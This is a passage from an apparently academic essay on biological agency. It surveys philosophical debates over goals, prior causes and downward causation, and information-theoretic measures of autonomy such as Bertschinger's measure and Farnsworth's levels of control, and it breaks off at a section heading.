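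Dennett pressed the point in 1987 with a thought experiment. Someone wants to sleep in a frozen capsule until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with other robots that have similar jobs. Since the builder can't foresee what will happen, the robot must be able to make its own plans. However clever it becomes, its goals still derive from the builder's wish to survive. Dennett observes that we are much the same kind of machine, produced by evolution to preserve our genes, so if a derived goal isn't a real goal, we have no real goals either.

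One reply is that the missile gets its goal from an engineer who has a target in mind. The stag doesn't get its goal from anyone, because natural selection has nothing in mind and nobody wanted the stag to mate. This difference is real, but it lies in what made the stag and the missile. Suppose a laboratory assembled a cheetah that matched, atom for atom, one born on the savannah. If both were hungry and chasing gazelles, it would be odd if only the one born on the savannah could act.

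It seems more promising to say that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is. Parents deliberately give their children many goals, and these can still become the children's own. This view needs another test of ownership, and the organisational theorists' test is whether the system has something at stake. A missile is destroyed when it succeeds, and a thermostat is no better off in a warm room, but a cheetah that never catches anything starves. The test can't apply to each goal separately, because the salmon's last journey ends in its death. It could still apply to the whole system, since a salmon's life can at least go well or badly for it.

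Another possible test is whether a system can change its own goals. A thermostat's setting changes only when someone turns the dial. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* discusses a proposal by Rama, who argues that an organism's physiology varies the means of reaching a fixed goal, while its development determines what its goals can be. A caterpillar grows from an animal that looks for leaves into one that looks for nectar and mates, but it doesn't choose this change. If agents had to choose their goals, they would face the regress that Strawson found in the choice of character. An organism can at most have goals that arise and change through processes in its own body.

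Whichever test one prefers, requiring an agent to have its own goals brings one kind of independence back into a theory that began with flexible behaviour alone. Naturalists who exclude the missile because someone else set its target rely on an idea that rationalists would recognise, that an agent mustn't simply carry out what something outside it has settled. But this doesn't require independence from prior causes. Even if hunger, and the selection that shaped it, fully explain why the cheetah wants the gazelle, the goal is still the cheetah's.

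### Fulda's dilemma and his solution

The organisational account excludes the missile because the missile's parts don't keep one another in existence, so it lacks closure of constraints. But according to Fulda, the account misdescribes goals. Its leading recent defenders, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, identify the goal of an organism's actions with the maintenance of its whole organisation. Yet an animal can aim to eat a particular insect, or to cool down slightly, and it won't die if it fails.

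Fulda also thinks the account offers the wrong kind of explanation. A bacterium stays alive partly by turning its flagellum, the tail that drives it through the water. This is a fact about causes and effects, and we can't learn from it what the bacterium would have done if the sugar had been somewhere else. Fulda thinks we need to know this to see why one response was appropriate and another would not have been.

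The ecological account supplies the information but leaves out the organism's internal workings, so it does not specify what kind of physical system could behave like this. Naturalists therefore seem to face a dilemma. If they define agency by its physical causes, goals lose their distinctive place in explanation, but if they define it by a pattern of behaviour, they leave its place in the physical world unexplained.

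Fulda traces the dilemma to two standards for counting something as natural. Oxygen meets the stricter one, because an atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons, and this structure explains how it behaves. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flow, meets only the looser one. Honey, water and milk have very different molecules, but all are viscous. Their viscosity comes from their molecules, yet physicists can describe how they flow without mentioning molecules. Systems with the same large-scale behaviour despite different small-scale details belong to what physicists call a universality class.

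If agency is like viscosity, the two accounts can be combined, and Fulda proposes doing this in two stages. Biologists first identify agents by their behaviour, using the language of goals, repertoires and affordances. They then look for the kinds of organisation that make such behaviour possible. For living things, the best candidate is closure of constraints. This second stage explains agency but doesn't define it. Fulda therefore keeps the mechanism proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues but rejects their requirement that a proper definition refer to what is inside the system.

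This is a sensible division of labour, but it brings back the problem of the missile. If behaviour alone decides membership of the class, the missile is a member, since its flight has the same counterfactual pattern as the cheetah's chase. Closure of constraints would exclude it, but Fulda doesn't let internal facts decide membership. He could accept the missile as a very limited agent, or let a system's organisation determine whether its goals are its own. The second choice seems closer to what he wants, but it makes organisation part of the definition of agency after all. The comparison with viscosity is also rather generous, because physicists can measure viscosity and explain why molecular details make so little difference to it, while agency has no agreed measure and no comparable explanation.

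### A concept without a research programme?

Some biologists think the concept of agency is unnecessary. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that there are two kinds of goal-directedness. Humans, and perhaps a few other animals with complex brains, represent goals in their minds. In every other organism, goal-directedness is simply adaptation. Natural selection explains why it exists, and feedback mechanisms at several scales explain how it works, which leaves nothing for "agency" to explain.

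DiFrisco and Gawne's examples include *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials. In the breeding season the males mate so frantically that they become anaemic, bleed internally and soon die, while males that researchers keep away from females live longer. For DiFrisco and Gawne, the only testable question is whether the frantic males leave more offspring, even if their behaviour looks self-destructive. Selection also lets them explain mistakes easily. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently taking the shiny surface for water, and this is a mistake because the same response led their ancestors to real water. The same explanation covers the moth that flies into a flame, a case that was awkward for theories of self-maintenance.

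DiFrisco and Gawne object to the ecological account on the grounds that persistence and plasticity are far too common. Animals reach death from many starting points and by many routes, but nobody thinks death is their goal. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a mouse that escapes from an owl doesn't look for another way to die. The mouse would not have done whatever dying required, whereas the cheetah chasing a gazelle would have done whatever catching it required.

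A related objection, which they take from the philosopher Samir Okasha, is harder to answer. The same behaviour usually fits several different goals. A bacterium might be swimming towards sugar, nourishment, or whatever stimulates its receptors. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. Fulda explains the swimming by the nourishment that glucose affords, which suggests that the bacterium would behave differently if the chemical offered none. Adler's bacteria didn't, so their behaviour fits the goal of stimulating the receptors better than the goal of finding food. The best reason for saying they are after food is that swimming this way brought food to their ancestors, and that reason relies on natural selection.

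DiFrisco and Gawne also doubt that biologists could ever show that an organism as a whole had caused something. An experimenter can remove one of a cell's proteins or raise its temperature and see what follows, but can't change the whole cell without changing its parts. They deny, too, that a repertoire is special. *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and glucose is scarce, using a genetic switch that biologists understand well. The switch has two stable states, and although one could call the switching a choice, some lifeless chemical mixtures have several stable states.

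The science writer Philip Ball replies in *A response to ‘Biological agency’* that the critique rests on a category error. He regards agency as a phenomenon that needs a mechanistic explanation, so it can't be a rival to one. Light absorption and the movement of electrons account for everything that happens in photosynthesis, yet nobody rejects the concept. Natural selection explains why there are hares that run from foxes, but which way a hare turns in a particular chase depends on the terrain, how tired it is and what it has learnt. Ball holds that evolution gave organisms goals just as it gave them eyes, and knowing why eyes evolved doesn't make optics redundant.

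Ball is right that a trait isn't identical with adaptation just because selection produced it. He is less convincing on what the word "agency" adds. Biologists can tell whether a leaf is photosynthesising because photosynthesis has known inputs and products, but they have no agreed way to tell whether a bacterium is exercising agency. Ball hopes that a theory of agency will one day explain how organisms set goals and resolve conflicts between them. He also grants that some of the writers DiFrisco and Gawne criticise have claimed too much.

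The argument has continued in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work with Walsh was one of the main targets of criticism, says that she never meant conscious desires or non-physical forces, and that agency throughout the living world is a testable hypothesis. DiFrisco maintains that talk of an organism's decisions is a convenient shorthand for a mechanism that operates at several scales and can respond to context and conflicting signals. A naturalist could accept almost all of this, because such a mechanism is very close to what the ecological account means by flexibility. The remaining dispute is whether the organism's goals are more than the effects that selection favoured.

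Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter, who defend the concept of agency, accept in Quanta Magazine that it still needs a theory that could guide research. Potter thinks the best way to get one is to find measurable indicators for the different dimensions of agency. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, see a more modest use for goals. An explanation that mentions goals can be shorter and need less computation than one that spells out each step, and it can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but it may also leave things out.

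Desmond and Huneman offer a compromise taken from Kant. They agree with Walsh that biologists need explanations that mention agency, but they deny that agency is part of the world in the way mass is. Rational agents like us, they argue, can't avoid seeing organisms as agents. This would explain why biologists keep returning to the concept despite its critics. It would also mean that no experiment on *Stentor* could show that the cell really is an agent, which neither Walsh nor Sultan is likely to accept.

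## Whether an action with prior causes can be the agent's own

A cheetah's goal can be its own even if hunger and natural selection explain why it has that goal. This leaves open whether the chase is the cheetah's own doing or only something that hunger, nerves and muscles bring about in it. Rationalists and biological naturalists agree that an action must come from the agent and not merely pass through it. Rationalists conclude that earlier events can't determine what the agent does, while most naturalists think they can, as long as they do so through the agent's own organisation.

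### The disappearing agent

In a 1992 article, David Velleman described a case that seems to fit the standard theory of action but leave out the agent's part in it. He imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His friend's offhand remarks provoke him, he raises his voice, and they part in anger. Later he realises that old grievances had built up until he had resolved to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his words so hurtful. His desires caused an intention and the intention caused the words, without the loss of control that Davidson's climber suffers. Yet Velleman thinks he might reasonably say that his resentment, not he, was speaking.

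In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) explain that an agent is not identical to any particular belief, desire or goal. If such states wholly determine what someone does, it is hard to see what the agent has contributed, which philosophers call the problem of the disappearing agent.

Velleman's own solution keeps to causation by mental states. He looks for a state that could play the agent's role and chooses the desire to act in accordance with reasons. People can stand back from their resentment and ask whether it gives them a good reason to act, but they can't stand back from this desire in the same way, because it moves them to ask. The agent takes part in an action when this desire adds its force to the motive with the best reasons behind it, which it did not do in the quarrel.

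Jennifer Hornsby objected that the standard account leaves the agent out of every action, including turning on a light, and not only out of actions that people later disown. If a chain of mental events contains no agent, adding another mental event won't supply one. She prefers to describe an action as a person's bringing something about. Her view differs from Chisholm's because she denies that people cause their own actions.

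Hornsby seems right about how far the problem extends. Velleman's solution also doesn't work for a cheetah, which presumably has no desire to act in accordance with reasons. But Hornsby's alternative doesn't explain how a being made of cells could bring something about as a whole, which is what a naturalist most wants to know.

### Causal threads and the agent's nature

Skewes and Hooker (2008), in *Bio-agency and the problem of action*, attribute the difficulty of seeing a caused action as the agent's own to the usual picture of causation, in which efficient causes form threads from one event to the next. Aristotle and Kant required autonomous activity to originate within the self, and attempts to meet this requirement have ended by adding something ad hoc from outside physics. Skewes and Hooker think the thread picture fails because it does not allow an agent's nature to determine an action,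 so the action cannot express that nature.

Suppose a dinner guest makes a cruel joke about another guest, and the host changes the subject. The sound reaches the host's ears, nerves carry signals to her brain, and other nerves move her tongue. Tracing this causal chain reveals a series of events, none of which is the host. Her dislike of cruelty matters too, but on this picture it is part of another chain, which perhaps began with something her grandmother said. Every chain that leads to her words can be traced back to causes outside her.

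The reasoning probably runs as follows:

1. An action is the agent's own only if the agent's nature determines it.
2. If causation consists of threads, only the events on those threads determine an action.
3. An agent's nature is not an event or a collection of events, because it consists in how the agent's processes work together.
4. Therefore, if causation consists of threads, no action is the agent's own.

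If this is right, an uncaused beginning would not help make the action the host's own. It would start one thread in her brain without connecting that start to her nature, just as a decaying atom there could.

Skewes and Hooker therefore accept that actions have prior causes, but replace the picture with one from biology, where the organisation of a self-maintaining system affects what each of its processes does. A kite, which Hooker uses to explain how parts can hold together, is a simple example. Air molecules strike it all over, and because the molecules of its surface hold together, the surface combines these impacts into a single lift on the frame. The same impacts would only scatter a handful of confetti.

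An organism combines influences in a much more complex way, and it changes as it does so. According to Hooker, the surroundings an organism has lived in give it a unique internal organisation, especially if it can learn. On this view, the grandmother's remark altered how the host responds to many things, and it now has its effects, such as her change of subject, only in combination with everything else she has learnt.

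A defender of threads can reply that any such organisation can be redrawn as threads. Feedback takes time, so when two processes affect each other, each affects a later stage of the other. Redrawn this way, a cell is a very large net of events, all with earlier causes. This reply seems correct, so the biological model need not involve a new kind of causation. Hooker concedes that the usual mathematics of dynamical systems doesn't represent organisation, since it can treat a metabolic cycle and a pendulum as equivalent oscillators. He regards this as a gap in the mathematics that nobody yet knows how to fill.

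The remaining point is about explanation. If the guest had made the same joke in French or written it on a card, different signals would have reached the host's brain, but she would still have changed the subject. We can learn this from facts about how she is organised, but not from a list of the events that actually occurred.

It also isn't enough for an agent's nature to determine the action. Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, gives the example of potassium, which darts about on the surface and catches fire when dropped into water. Its path probably depends on its size and shape, its speed on landing, the temperature of the water and the shape of the vessel. Potassium behaves like this because of what it is, yet it isn't acting. Hooker could answer that a lump of potassium has no organisation to maintain, and that the reaction uses it up. This is a good answer, but it suggests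 that organisation, rather than determination, distinguishes the host from the potassium.

### What the parts leave for the whole to do

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim doubted that a whole could be a cause in addition to its parts. Potter and Mitchell quote him asking why the physical basis of a higher-level state could not do all the causal work attributed to that state. Applied to the host, his exclusion argument is roughly this:

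1. The host's overall state can't differ unless the state of her particles differs.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of her tongue is a physical event, so some earlier state of the particles was sufficient for it.
3. The host's overall state is not identical with the state of her particles.
4. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in unusual cases such as two gunmen whose bullets hit a victim's heart at the same moment.
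5. Therefore, the host's overall state does not cause her tongue to move.

The argument doesn't need determinism. If physics yields only probabilities, one can replace "sufficient cause" with "whatever fixes the probability of the effect".

If having prior causes means that an agent does nothing itself, the same seems to be true of kidneys and genes. Potter and Mitchell make a similar point when they argue that anyone who says neurons, and not beliefs, cause our actions has to explain why they stop at neurons and don't go on to ions or quantum fields. An argument which implies that kidneys do nothing probably has a false premise, though this doesn't tell us which one.

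Kim himself accepted that some wholes have causal powers that their parts lack. A table with a mass of ten kilograms can do things that none of its parts could do alone. This raises no problem because the table's mass just consists in its parts having certain masses and belonging to one table. An organism's organisation may be a property of the same sort, since it consists in the properties of the parts and how they affect one another. In that case it doesn't compete with the particles as a cause, because it isn't separate from the particles arranged that way. This reply to Kim requires the fewest assumptions, and it gives a naturalist like Hooker most of what he needs.

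However, the host could have had the same organisation with slightly different particles. Potter and Mitchell stress that an organism keeps replacing its atoms while the pattern of its activity persists. Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learnt to peck at red things and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, so the triangle's being red seems a better candidate for the cause. Similarly, the host would have said the same thing if a few atoms in her brain had been elsewhere, which favours her organisation over the exact state of her particles as the cause of what she said.

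Kim's defenders can say that this shows only which description is more useful. The disagreement is then largely about what counts as a cause. The host's organisation has a strong claim to be the cause if a cause is whatever makes the difference to whether the effect happens, but the particles have a better claim if a cause must produce its effect through physical contact or a transfer of energy. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) argues for a broad view of causation that includes large-scale causes and causes that work through their meaning for the organism. On this view, an animal's behaviour depends mainly on what things mean to it, and much less on the physical details that carry the meaning at a given moment.

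### Steward on wholes and parts

Steward wants more than Kim's concession allows. She regards an action as a case of downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts, and she thinks many animals are capable of it. She often gives her cat a bowl of wet food and a bowl of dry, and when the cat walks to one of them, its cells go with it. Downward causation isn't enough for action, however, because a wheel rolling downhill also carries its molecules along. Steward thinks the important difference is that the cat settles which bowl it goes to at the time, whereas what the potassium does is already settled.

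She suggests, somewhat speculatively, that the structure of organisms helps show how this is possible. An organism contains systems within systems, each with a function in a larger one. For example, a muscle cell in the cat's leg contracts as part of a step, the step is part of a walk across the kitchen, and the walk is part of getting something to eat. Someone who studied only the muscle cell would not know why it contracted just then.

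Kim could reply that these larger systems are also arrangements of particles, and that an earlier arrangement was sufficient for the later one. Steward can reject the second claim because she doesn't believe that earlier conditions settle everything an animal does. But then her answer depends on physics leaving the cat's choice open, and the hierarchy inside the cat doesn't by itself show that physics does.

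A difficulty remains even if the choice is undetermined. Suppose the state of the cat's particles gives it a 70 per cent chance of going to the wet food. If the cat can change that chance, physics is incomplete. If it can't, the particles have already fixed everything about the choice that can be fixed in advance. Steward could reply that the cat doesn't need to change the chance, because it settles which of the possible outcomes occurs. This is consistent, but over a thousand dinners the cat would then choose the wet food about as often as if nothing had settled the matter.

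Steward argues partly from our ordinary view that animals decide things for themselves. Most people would agree that what a cat eats depends partly on the cat. But they might mean that it depends on how hungry the cat is, what it likes and what it ate yesterday, which a determinist can accept. Steward needs a further argument to show that the cat could have chosen different food with its hunger, tastes and memories exactly the same.

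### Naturalists who keep some independence

Potter and Mitchell also want the whole organism to have a causal power that doesn't reduce to the powers of its parts. They see three threats to it. Physics at the smallest scale might do all the causing, some part inside the organism might do it, or the surroundings might simply push the organism about. They propose eight criteria, all matters of degree, which together are supposed to deal with these threats:

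1. Thermodynamic autonomy: the system has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. Persistence: it lasts long enough to have effects.
3. Endogenous activity: it partly initiates what it does.
4. Holistic integration: its parts work together so closely that no subset of them accounts for its behaviour.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: physics at the smallest scale leaves some of what happens open.
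6. Multiple realisability: different physical details can underlie the same large-scale state.
7. Historicity: what it does now depends on its past.
8. Agent-level normativity: things can go well or badly for the system as a whole.

The boundary matters partly because of how signals cross it. A receptor in a cell's membrane binds a chemical on the outside and changes shape on the inside. The chemical itself stays out, and the cell's response depends on the cell's state, so the surroundings influence the response without fully determining it.

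As evidence of endogenous activity, Potter and Mitchell cite brain scans in which a task typically adds only 1 or 2 per cent to the background activity of the relevant areas. They also cite central pattern generators, networks of nerve cells that produce the rhythms of walking, swimming and flying without a rhythmic signal from outside. This is good evidence against the idea that stimuli drive everything an animal does. But it doesn't show that the past doesn't fully determine an animal's behaviour, since the brain's activity at one moment could follow entirely from its activity just before. Endogenous activity also doesn't always belong to the agent. Researchers can remove a lamprey's spinal cord, keep it in a chemical bath and still record the rhythm of swimming, even though the isolated cord has no goal.

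This view differs most clearly from Hooker's in relying on low-level indeterminacy, which Hooker's does not need. In his later thesis, Potter goes further and argues that modern physics does not support the claim that the past determines our choices. He also offers a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically open to the agent, who controls which one occurs. He therefore defends, as part of the natural world, much of what Chisholm thought was a divine prerogative. Potter still has to explain what Alice controls when she lies in one replay and tells the truth in the next. But if he is right, a naturalist can believe in open choices.

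Babcock and McShea require much less. On their theory, a thing pursues a goal when a larger field that contains it guides it. Even a rock falling down a well qualifies to a very small extent, because gravity directs it to the bottom. A better example is a dung beetle that rolls its ball away from the dung heap before other beetles can steal it. The beetle steers by the polarised light in the sky, and if an experimenter covers its head with a small shield, it can no longer get away from the heap.

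On this theory, a system is an agent to the extent that the guiding field lies inside it. Babcock and McShea compare a swimmer carried out to sea by a rip current with another who swims out to get away from noisy children. Both move away from the shore, but only the second is acting. The wish for quiet, which they take to be a large-scale pattern of brain activity, guides the smaller motor centres within it. The children caused the wish, but the swimming is still the swimmer's own.

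The theory handles the swimmers well, but a cause can be inside an agent without being the agent's own. Certain hairworms grow inside crickets and then make them jump into water, where the worms breed. The guidance comes from inside the cricket, but the jump serves the worm. Babcock and McShea can reply, surely rightly, that the worm isn't part of the cricket, but they then need to say what makes something part of an organism. The mutual dependence that Hooker describes is the obvious candidate. Velleman's resentment is a harder case, because it was as much a part of him as his wish to make peace.

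### Deliberation and inventiveness

Some naturalists worry less about prior causes in general than about natural selection. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* starts from a puzzle about the idea that an agent causes its own behaviour. A cause normally differs from its effect, so it isn't clear what causing oneself to do something could mean. The paper represents an organism's behaviour as a function of what its senses receive,

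$B = f(\Gamma)$,

where $B$ is the behaviour and $\Gamma$ the sensory input, and asks what explains $f$. If natural selection has fixed the response to each kind of input, the paper holds that selection is the real cause, and the organism causes its own behaviour no more than a robot lawnmower does.

However, selection can't determine everything in advance. An animal may face a situation that its ancestors never met, or have several inherited goals that favour different actions. It then has to weigh its options, which the paper calls deliberation. In physical terms, this resembles breaking a symmetry. For example, a bird's inherited preferences might rank two possible mates equally, and the bird has to pick one. But a pencil balanced on its point also breaks a symmetry when it falls, so the theory still has to explain why the bird, unlike the pencil, is making a choice.

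*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* also appeals to the mathematical result that no algorithm can find the best plan in every problem of planning with incomplete information. The paper takes this to mean that no set of commands fully determines what an organism in such conditions will do. But an animal that makes do with a rough plan could still be following rules produced by selection. The paper also allows that sensory input might causally determine the behaviour, so it argues for independence from selection's instructions, not from prior causes.

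Another proposal drops goals and identifies agency with inventiveness. Its defenders object that, in theories where an organism chooses from a repertoire, the options already exist and selection has set the goals. They add that these theories treat the organism as a rational chooser, even though their proponents deny it. On the defenders' own view, an organism is an agent if it triggers behaviour outside its known repertoire and only its particular relation to its surroundings can explain the form of that behaviour. Animal play is a promising place to look for such behaviour.

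Inventiveness seems better as evidence for agency than as a definition of it. In 1953, on the Japanese island of Koshima, a young macaque began to wash sweet potatoes before eating them, and other monkeys later did the same. It is natural to credit her with the discovery. If agency required inventiveness, however, she would no longer have counted as an agent when she washed potatoes once washing had become part of her repertoire, and a salmon leaping at a waterfall might never count as one. Whether researchers already know of a behaviour also can't affect whether the animal is acting. The macaque's invention is good evidence that natural selection hadn't determined the details of her behaviour, but it doesn't show whether her own past had.

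### Whether organisation answers the defender of uncaused agency

Skewes and Hooker disagree with Chisholm most directly about determination. They think an action expresses an agent because the agent's nature determines the action. Chisholm thinks that if someone's nature determined an act, and they couldn't help having that nature, then they couldn't have held back from the act.

Alice's replays are a problem for Chisholm because her nature is the same in all of them, so it is hard to see why either choice expresses her better than the other would have. But someone can express a trait without being compelled to, as a fairly honest person does by telling the truth in most of the replays. The organisational theory could accept this, since an organisation may make an action likely without making it inevitable.

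A thought experiment by Alfred Mele challenges the organisational theory. Diana, a goddess who knows everything about a deterministic world, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will cause it. Ernie grows up normally and acts after careful thought, on values he has no wish to change. His organisation determines what he does, so the organisational theory counts the action as his own. Yet many people feel that he isn't free or responsible, and an ordinary person in a deterministic world seems to differ from him only in that nobody planned the outcome.

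The most reasonable view is that Ernie acts, whether or not he deserves blame. His action depends on his own beliefs and values rather than on Diana moving his body, and he would have responded in his own way to different circumstances. This answers the objection that an agent with prior causes is only a place where causes meet. It doesn't answer the consequence argument, because Ernie still can't change the past that led to his action. Nor does it show that he created his own character, which Strawson's regress argument requires.

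For rationalists concerned with moral responsibility, the organisational theory addresses a different question, since Hooker counts even a bacterium as an elementary agent, and bacteria are not morally responsible for what they do. Steward is a more direct opponent because she asks the same question as the naturalists. She found that some of the most prominent explanations of the free will problem on the internet all confined it to human beings, a restriction she suspects has religious roots. In her view, the human problem is one version of a more general problem about how anything in nature can act. If an animal can act only by settling what was previously unsettled, no amount of organisation will make a deterministic animal an agent.

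The best reply to Steward is that even if we learned that a cat's brain was deterministic, we would still need to distinguish a cat that walks to its bowl from one that somebody carries there. The walking cat would still be looking for food, and if somebody put a chair in its way, it would go round it. Steward could accept that this difference would remain but insist that it isn't what we meant when we said the choice was up to the cat.

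## Measuring causal independence and flexibility

When somebody carries a cat to its bowl, an observer can predict where the cat will end up from the person's destination alone. If the cat walks there by itself, the observer also needs to know something about the cat, such as how hungry it is. Potter and Mitchell rely on this kind of difference to argue that a system can't be the cause of its actions if someone could predict them from external states alone. Information theory can quantify this difference.

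### What a system's state reveals about its next state

Shannon measured uncertainty in bits and called the amount of it "entropy". A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among four equally likely cards has two bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In general, if $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$.

$H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is how much knowing $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$, so $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$.

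Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, used these quantities to make what they called a tentative proposal for measuring how autonomous a system is. Let $S$ be the system's present state, $S'$ its next state and $E$ the state of its environment. In its simplest form, their measure is

$I(S';S \mid E) = H(S' \mid E) - H(S' \mid S, E)$.

This measures how much knowing the system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state for someone who already knows the environment. The term $H(S' \mid E)$ is the uncertainty for someone who knows only the environment. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) shows that this term is above zero if different actions are possible in the same environment, and it is zero for the carried cat. The formula then subtracts $H(S' \mid S, E)$, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both the environment and the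 system's present state.

The full proposal uses the environment's history as well as its present state, because a system's state may just be a record of what happened to it. Suppose a machine stores its last two inputs, each of which is a random bit. At every step it takes in a new input and discards the older of the two it had. One stored input therefore carries over from the present state to the next, and the simple formula gives the machine one bit of autonomy. But that bit came from the environment one step earlier. Someone who knew the environment's last two states would learn nothing more by looking at the machine. The version for longer histories takes this into account:

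$A_m = I(S_{n+1};S_n \mid E_n, E_{n-1}, \ldots, E_{n-m})$,

where $n$ numbers the time steps and $m$ is how many earlier states of the environment to include. With $m = 1$, the machine's score falls to zero.

The choice of $m$ matters a great deal for agents that learn. The dinner host's dislike of cruelty came partly from something her grandmother said. With a short history, the dislike counts as hers, but with a long enough history, her grandmother's remark counts as part of the environment. In a deterministic world, a complete history going back before her birth would leave no uncertainty about anything she does, so her autonomy would be zero. Van Inwagen's consequence argument starts from the same fact. The measure therefore can't settle his dispute with compatibilists, since each side could choose the length of history that supports its view.

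### Four one-bit machines

Four simple machines show what the measure detects. Each machine has a state of 0 or 1 and receives an input of 0 or 1 at every step. All four combinations of state and input are equally likely.

- The clock changes its state at every step, whatever the input.
- The copier takes on the value of its input.
- The coin-flipper chooses its next state at random.
- The switch changes its state when the input is 1 and keeps it when the input is 0.

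Autonomy can be compared with responsiveness, $I(S';E \mid S)$, which measures how much knowing the environment reduces uncertainty about the system's next state when its present state is already known. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) define both quantities in *The Information Theory of Individuality* and interpret responsiveness as new information flowing into the system. The last column of the table gives the uncertainty about the next state that remains when both the present state and the input are known.

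| Machine | Autonomy, $I(S';S \mid E)$ | Responsiveness, $I(S';E \mid S)$ | Left open, $H(S' \mid S,E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only the input can't predict the clock at all, but learning its present state removes the whole bit of uncertainty. Its autonomy is therefore 1 − 0 = 1. The coin-flipper is just as unpredictable from its input, but learning its present state doesn't help, so its autonomy is 1 − 1 = 0. The measure gives the two machines different scores because it doesn't count randomness as self-determination, whereas a test of only whether the environment controls them would score them the same.

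The clock gets the maximum score for autonomy even though its past completely determines what it does. It scores one bit because the observer doesn't know which state it started in. Bertschinger and colleagues also applied their measure to gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid of the Game of Life, a computer model in which fixed rules turn cells on and off. *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025) uses the same model to try out separate measures of under-determination and self-determination. Because the rules determine everything that happens on the grid, neither term can mean that the past leaves more than one future possible.

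An undetermined choice of the kind Chisholm and O'Connor describe would add to the last column. If Alice lies in one replay and tells the truth in the next, even full knowledge of her earlier states wouldn't settle which she will do. A defender of agent causation wouldn't expect Alice's contribution to appear in that column, but in the data her choice would look the same as the coin-flipper's.

The switch scores highest on both measures, yet a push-button bedside lamp works in exactly the same way. Whether a press turns it on or off depends on its present state, but nothing is good or bad for the lamp. No refinement of the two formulas would fix this, because they depend only on probabilities, not on what the states are. If a thermostat were wired backwards, so that it heated a warm room and stopped heating a cold one, its state would depend on the temperature just as closely as before. Both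 scores could stay the same even though the device did the opposite of its job, so neither score measures whether a system has goals.

The switch also raises a puzzle about credit. Its next state contains only one bit, but it scores a bit for autonomy and another for responsiveness. The total information that the state and the input give about the next state can be divided in two ways:

$I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S \mid E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E \mid S)$.

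For the switch, both sums are 0 + 1. Knowing only the input or only the present state doesn't help predict the next state, but knowing both is enough to predict it exactly. The two scores therefore count the same bit. Information theorists call this joint dependence synergy, and Bertschinger and colleagues concede that when it occurs, one can't attribute causation to the system or the environment alone.

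Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, suggest counting only a system's unique information, meaning what its present state reveals on its own and the environment doesn't. The switch's autonomy would then drop to zero. This seems reasonable for measuring independence, but it would be a mistake for measuring flexibility, because a flexible animal's behaviour usually depends on a combination of its own state and its surroundings. For example, whether a cheetah chases a gazelle depends on whether the cheetah is hungry and whether the gazelle is within reach, and either fact alone is a poor guide to what the cheetah will do.

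### Farnsworth's levels of control

Farnsworth (2018), in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, excludes the clock, the copier and the coin-flipper from the start. He requires that an agent's next state be neither random, nor wholly under external control, nor built into its structure as in clockwork. The lamp would get through, so he also requires a goal inside the system. His full definition of agency has five conditions:

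1. There is a definite entity that might have agency.
2. It has viable alternative actions to select from.
3. Nothing prevents it from taking at least two of them.
4. A non-random process inside it generates its "will", by which he means the immediate cause of its action.
5. In similar circumstances it may act otherwise, if a different will arises inside it.

The last condition resembles the rationalist's demand that an agent could have acted differently, but it allows something inside the agent to have been different too, so a deterministic system could meet it.

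Farnsworth proposes to count the levels of control that an agent exercises over itself. A star scores zero because, although the balance between its pressure and gravity keeps its size stable, it contains no record of the size it should be. An organism that regulates its salt concentration has a set-point, a stored value that it works to maintain, so it has one level. If it also works out for itself what the set-point should be, to serve some higher goal, it has two. The bacterium *E. coli* has only one level because it inherited the rules that govern its swimming and can't rewrite them. Animals with nervous systems can have more because they can learn, remember and compare the likely results of different actions.

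This scale of agency takes goals into account, which the information measures don't. But the score depends partly on where the information came from. Inherited information is enough for the first level, as in *E. coli*, but an agent reaches the second only if it created some of the information that controls it. A laboratory copy of an adult cheetah would therefore score lower than the original because it hadn't learnt anything, although it would hunt in exactly the same way. Anyone who thinks that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is will find this hard to accept.

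Farnsworth suggests measuring an organism's wholeness with integrated information, a quantity from Giulio Tononi's disputed theory of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much more the parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states than they would if someone divided the system where the division made the least difference. Farnsworth thinks it can be useful whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness. In one study he cites, researchers calculated it for a simulation of 277 nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* and found it was above zero under a wide range of assumptions. Calculating it exactly takes a lot of work, even for small networks.

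### What happened when researchers applied the measures

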